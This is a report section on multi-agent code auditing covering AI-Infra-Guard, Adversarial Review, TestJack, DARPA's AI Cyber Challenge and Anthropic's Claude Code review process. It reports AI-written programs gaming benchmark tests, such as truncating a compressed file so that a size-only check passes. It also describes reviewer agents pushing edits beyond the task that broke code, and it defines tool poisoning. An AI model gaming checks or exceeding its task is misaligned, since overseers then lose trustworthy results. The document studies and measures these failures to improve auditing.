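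The value of b is unknown because the contamination studies deliberately used conflicting tasks. A company could estimate it by having people check a random sample of real tasks for cases where the agent retrieved something that didn't apply. About 600 tasks would be enough to measure a rate near 7% to within two percentage points. The company could measure g by running the same tasks with separate memories.

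For coding teams, the comparison should count the programs that pass hidden tests, since cheating inflates the pass rate on visible tests. The same agents should work on the same problems in three ways: without access to teammates' code, with access to all of it, and with access only to code that has passed the hidden tests. The set should include hard problems, where cheating spread most easily in the Meta study. If the agents without access solve fewer problems than those with full access, isolation does more harm than good. If agents with access only to tested code solve the most, the team can keep sharing code and focus on the tests.

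## What divided roles add to code auditing

A code audit is a search of existing code for defects or vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. Most of the critics described so far judged one new piece of work against a request. An auditor has no request pointing to the problem, so it must decide where to look, and it produces a list of findings instead of a verdict.

False alarms are a bigger problem in an audit because most existing code is sound. Suppose 10 of a project's 2,000 functions contain a vulnerability, and an auditor flags eight of them along with 2% of the sound ones. It reports

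8 real flaws and 0.02 × 1,990 ≈ 40 false alarms,

so five out of six findings are wrong. If a second agent dismisses 90% of the false alarms and one of the real flaws, the list shrinks to seven real flaws and four false alarms. This is the main argument for dividing an audit between agents. But the second agent only removes findings, so it can't recover a flaw that the first one missed.

Reviewing a change can also turn into an audit of existing code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one proposed change to Claude Code went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was already there.

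### Mapping, searching and filtering

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source security scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. One part of it audits MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. If the source code is available, three agents work in turn:

1. The first maps the project and passes on a description of it.
2. The second reads the code and looks for flaws.
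3. The third reviews the candidate findings, removes false alarms and writes the report.

The agents can read files inside the project's folder and search them for suspicious patterns. Their instructions describe ten kinds of flaw, including command injection, where an attacker gets the server to run commands, and tool poisoning, where a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the agent that uses it. Much of each instruction lists what not to report, such as flaws that nobody can trigger over the network. Yang and colleagues consider over-reporting the main failure of language-model auditors.

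When the auditor has access only to a running server, a four-stage version sends test attacks to the server's tools. The auditor wrote those attacks itself, so it may treat only the server's responses as evidence. For example, it can cite a reply that contains a database's contents, but not the request that tried to break into the database.

The published measurements are for a related scanner that checks skill packages, the reusable instructions and code that users install in their agents. It collects suspicious patterns automatically and gives them to one auditing agent, so the results don't show what a separate reviewer adds. These are three of the nine models tested. The last column is a calculation for a marketplace where 1% of skills are harmful:

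| Model | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Flagged skills that are harmful, in the test | Flagged skills that are harmful, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 97% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% | 99% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% | 93% | 5% |

The benchmark has 5,520 cases, but the rates for all nine models are consistent with a set of only 390 harmful and 166 harmless skills. Because 70% of those skills are harmful, false alarms hardly affect the fourth column. In a real marketplace, false alarms could outnumber true findings, even with the best of these models.

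A filtering stage can also fail without anyone noticing. A developer writing on alexop.dev built an audit that mapped a whole codebase, reviewed it and then verified the findings. The first verifier confirmed all 43 findings. The developer replaced it with a stronger model that examines each finding separately and rejects it by default.

### A critic for the reviewer

In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), the main agent writes the code and a reviewer lists its faults. A critic then disputes findings or adds missed ones, and the reviewer responds. This exchange lasts up to five rounds, during which no agent may edit the code. Once the two agree, the main agent makes the corrections and the process starts again. It ends when the critic immediately agrees with a review that found no faults.

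Qiu and Gill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role and compared the method with simpler ones. In MARS, the largest alternative, three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reports.

| Method | Agents | Programming problems solved (of 105) | Review score, F1 (100 changes) | Bug reports resolved (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 0.495 | – |
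| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review with evidence rule | 3 | – | 0.533 | – |

Adding one or two reviewers didn't help on the programming problems. Adversarial Review solved about ten more problems than the agent alone and five more than MARS, though the lead over MARS could easily be chance.

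The review score, an F1 measure of how well an agent's comments match a human reviewer's, is more informative about auditing. The original version scored lowest. In one case, the reviewer listed a real bug and some vague worries, and the critic agreed with them all and added another. In a second, the critic found a real bug but dropped it after the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code.

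Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions so that a critic that disagrees with a finding must either cite code that contradicts it or state that it has only a concern. If it has only a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms the bug or withdraw the finding. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533 with the same agents in the same arrangement, so the gain came from the evidence rule, not from adding a role. Some of the gain may be due to tuning, since they wrote the rule to fix failures on the same 100 changes.

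We can't tell whether the rule removed false findings or added true ones. An F1 of 0.533 could mean that 80% of the comments were valid and covered 40% of the human reviewer's comments, or the reverse. The measure also counts a real bug as a false finding if the reviewer didn't mention it.

Adversarial Review resolved 18 more of the 500 bug reports than the agent alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. It also caused some failures. In one task, the agent only had to add an argument to a function that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user read a table separately, the critic didn't object that this was outside the task, and the main agent's extra changes broke the program. Imbue (2026) found the same problem in a small test of its own reviewer. The reviewer raised issues with eight of 15 correct solutions, mostly requests for more tests, and one solution broke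 because the agent making the corrections changed more than the issue required.

An audit can avoid this damage by reporting findings without editing the code. It still needs a way to settle disputes. Since a citation only shows that a line exists, the audit can run the code to check what the line does.

### A test behind every finding

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, audited programs that had already passed coding benchmarks. Their system, TestJack, calls a program wrong only if it can produce a test that meets three conditions:

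- the test checks something the task requires;
- the benchmark's own reference solution passes it;
- the audited program fails it.

An audit agent breaks the task into separate requirements, looks for those the program may violate and writes tests for them. It runs each test on the program and on the reference solution. A reviewer agent rejects any test that requires behaviour the task didn't ask for. The reviewer must judge this from the task alone, because the reference solution also contains choices that the task left open.

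One of the audited programs had to make a compressed file smaller than another file. When the compressed file was too large, the program cut off its end to make it one byte smaller than the other file. This corrupted the compressed file, but the benchmark's test compared only the sizes. A test that decompresses the file detects this cheat.

Both agents ran on GPT-5.5. The audited programs came from versions of Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini:

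| Benchmark | Programs that passed | Found wrong by TestJack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

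These results also affect evidence about critics, such as Opera's 8.9-point gain on DeepSWE. That gain was measured with the benchmark's original tests, so some of the extra successes may be programs that TestJack would reject.

A failed test proves that the program behaves differently from the reference solution. Whether the task required that behaviour is still a model's judgement, and a second version of TestJack shows how much depends on it. To save money, this version audits up to three programs per task and replays any test it accepts on all the others, without having the reviewer judge each new failure. On three of the benchmarks, it cost about $1.40 per program instead of $9. The two versions compare as follows:

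| | Cheap version: wrong | Cheap version: not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full version: wrong | 916 | 349 |
| Full version: not wrong | 947 | 719 |

They agreed on only 56% of the programs, compared with 48% expected by chance. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. A single test of an unclear requirement can cause every program for that task to be judged faulty. Some of the 947 may also have real faults that the full version missed. So the 34.4% is best treated as an estimate that depends on how strictly one interprets the tasks. BOBA-Bench had the opposite problem, as some of its hidden tests checked for more than the specification required.

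Most code has no reference solution. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends two other sources of evidence. A differential test runs an old and a new version on the same inputs and compares the results. A property test checks something that must always be true against thousands of generated inputs. For the date parser, the property could be that writing any valid date as day/month/year and parsing it returns the same date, although someone has to know that the day comes first to write this test. An auditor that ran it on the executor's first patch would find that 3 April comes back as 4 March.

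### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest outside test of automated auditing was a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on C and Java software in which organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that were already in the software. In the semifinal a year earlier, 37% of planted vulnerabilities were found and 25% were patched.

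Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the rules rewarded teams for proving a vulnerability with an input that made the program crash or behave abnormally. Organisers tested each patch against the inputs found by every team, so a patch had to block more than the one input its authors knew about. Some tasks also tested whether a system could recognise false alarms, but they included only 13 alerts, five of them false.

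The competition tested how well systems found flaws better than how well they avoided false alarms, because a team with half its submissions correct lost just 6% of its score on a challenge. The 86% counts every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so it isn't the share a typical system found.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but "task" here means a successful submission, and several teams could submit the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct vulnerabilities, including patching. Only $82,000 of the total went on language models, and the rest went on computing, which the systems needed to fuzz programs with generated inputs.

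Five of the seven systems combined fuzzing with language models that looked for flaws and wrote inputs to trigger them. The other two relied on fuzzing to find flaws and used models mainly for supporting jobs such as suggesting inputs. Fuzzing shows a model which parts of the program no input has reached yet, and a model's failed attempt to trigger a flaw can give the fuzzer a useful starting point.

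The top three teams all combined the methods but divided the work differently. Team Atlanta, the winner, ran several independent bug-finders that shared inputs, and eight patching agents with different strategies. Trail of Bits, in second place, broke the job into fixed steps and used models only where ordinary tools fell short. Theori, in third, had agents identify possible bugs, filter them and try to prove them, much as AI-Infra-Guard does. Since the teams also differed in skill, tools and spending, the ranking doesn't show which division of work is best.

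The October 2026 security proofs for software libraries are a newer large-scale result, but they have no catch rate to compare with the 86% because nobody knows how many bugs the libraries contained.

### Recording what each part is for

Auditors often have to work out what a piece of code was supposed to do. In *AuditCoder*, Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026) try to save them this work by keeping a record while agents write the program. The planner gives every subtask an identifier, a goal and rules for its inputs and outputs. Each piece of code belongs to exactly one subtask, and the record shows which type of agent wrote it, which checks it passed and how it changed later. For the date parser, an auditor could go straight from the line that swaps the numbers to the rule that the day comes first.

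The record also guides repairs. When a test fails, the system applies fixed rules to the record to choose which subtasks an agent may change. The rest of the code stays as it was, and the system undoes any repair that doesn't improve the results. If the evidence doesn't show clearly where to make a repair, the system doesn't make one.

Huang, Zhou and Lyu inserted one fault into each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder chose an area to repair in 93 programs, and that area contained the fault in 88. It repaired 85 faults, while two systems without a record like AuditCoder's repaired 86 and 87. Its repairs used 8–13% more tokens than theirs.

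Even the 88 correct areas are hard to interpret, because an area covering the whole program would always contain the fault. In a separate set of 44 natural failures, the chosen areas averaged 22% of the subtasks, but successful repairs changed about 56% of the lines. A few subtasks can therefore contain most of a program.

On average, 97.25% of a program's subtask records had all their fields filled in. Huang and colleagues point out that this measures completeness, and a complete record can still be wrong. If the planner misread the bug report, the record would link the faulty line to the wrong rule. The main reason to keep a record is to help people audit faster or more accurately, but they didn't test whether it does.

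### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Anthropic's own process combines most of these methods and applies them to changes before release. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes what happens to a typical change:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Others vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
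3. A separate security review follows. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.
4. A classifier decides from the risk whether zero, one or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.
5. The tests run again on the latest version of the whole project.
6. Anthropic's employees use the change first, and the public receives it gradually. The team can switch it off or reverse it quickly.

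Findings have more force in Anthropic's internal system than in the product it sells. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the product as modelled on the internal system, but the product's findings neither approve nor block a change, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*.

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

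These figures don't isolate the effect of review. The team also relies on tests, gradual release and quick repair, and has changed its process over time. A bug that the team fixes with a new change doesn't count as a revert, so the share of changes reverted could fall even if the number of bugs didn't. A better comparison would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to review with or without the voting agents, then count all the bugs found later.

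In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in this process is Claude. If Claude can't detect a problem, five Claude agents probably can't either. In paddo's tests, GPT-6 Sol omitted the same instruction in all four runs, while Claude Sonnet omitted it in none of its 80.

If the *SynthAVE* correlations for shopping labels also held for code, five Claude voters would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters, and five voters from different model families to about 2.1.

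Paddo also has a second model review changes after Claude has reviewed them. In 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one serious bug 29 times. This figure is rough because one large change accounts for 12 of the 29, some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews, and Claude decided which findings were real. The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude, so part of the benefit may come from reviewing the code twice. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, so a person or a model still has to check them.

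Paddo praises two other parts of Anthropic's process. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, which prevents a repeat of the 50-round review. The team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the reviewer's test score improves. These tests would have exposed a verifier that confirms all 43 findings.

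### Roles, evidence or computation?

Running code has the clearest benefit, because it settles disputes that two models could otherwise argue about indefinitely. In the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, a crash was enough to confirm a bug without a vote. But none of these projects ran the same audit with and without code execution, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

More computation also explains some of the gains. The version of TestJack that uses less computation has an early stage that writes extra tests from the task and reference solution, without using any submitted programs. Those tests caught 13.4% of the programs that the full audit judged wrong. After the system also audited a few submitted programs per task, the figure rose to 72.4%. Both stages ran code, so the difference came from the extra work and from access to the programs agents had written. In AuditCoder, allowing a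 round of repair raised the share of problems solved from 74% to 89% with one model, but that round also gave the system another attempt and the results of failed tests.

Evidence for the roles themselves is weaker. Adversarial Review did better than MARS with fewer agents, which suggests that letting a critic challenge the reviewer can help more than adding reviewers. But no single agent was given the same number of tokens to check its own work. Osmani reports that a separate grader with written criteria raised success by up to ten points over an ordinary prompting loop when Claude generated structured files. The grader and the criteria were introduced together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

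An experiment that separates the causes would give every arrangement the same model, the same audit instructions and the same total budget for models and computing:

| Arrangement | Who does the audit | Can it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent maps, searches and filters | No |
| B | Three agents, one for each stage | No |
| C | One agent maps, searches and filters | Yes |
| D | Three agents, one for each stage | Yes |

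Testing a single agent and a group of agents with separate roles, each with and without the ability to run code, would show what separate roles add and what running code adds. If separate roles help only when the agents can't run code, then a separate reviewer is mainly a substitute for a test. Repeating the single-agent tests with twice the budget would show how much one agent gains from more time.

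The test of the filtering agent needs one more control, because a filter that removes mostly false alarms may look useful even if the agent that reported the findings could have removed them just as well. The researchers should therefore have the reporting agent rank its own findings by confidence and keep only as many as the filtering agent kept. If the two shortened lists contain the same number of real flaws, the filtering agent has added nothing beyond a stricter threshold.

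The test projects should contain some planted flaws that crash the program and others, like the date-parser bug, that only produce wrong answers. Using only crashing flaws would give fuzzing an unfair advantage. People should check every finding that doesn't match a planted flaw before counting it as a false alarm, since the systems in DARPA's final found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers hadn't planted.

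The experiment would need about 150 planted flaws, compared with the 63 in DARPA's final, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%. This assumes that the two arrangements give different results on a fifth of the flaws.
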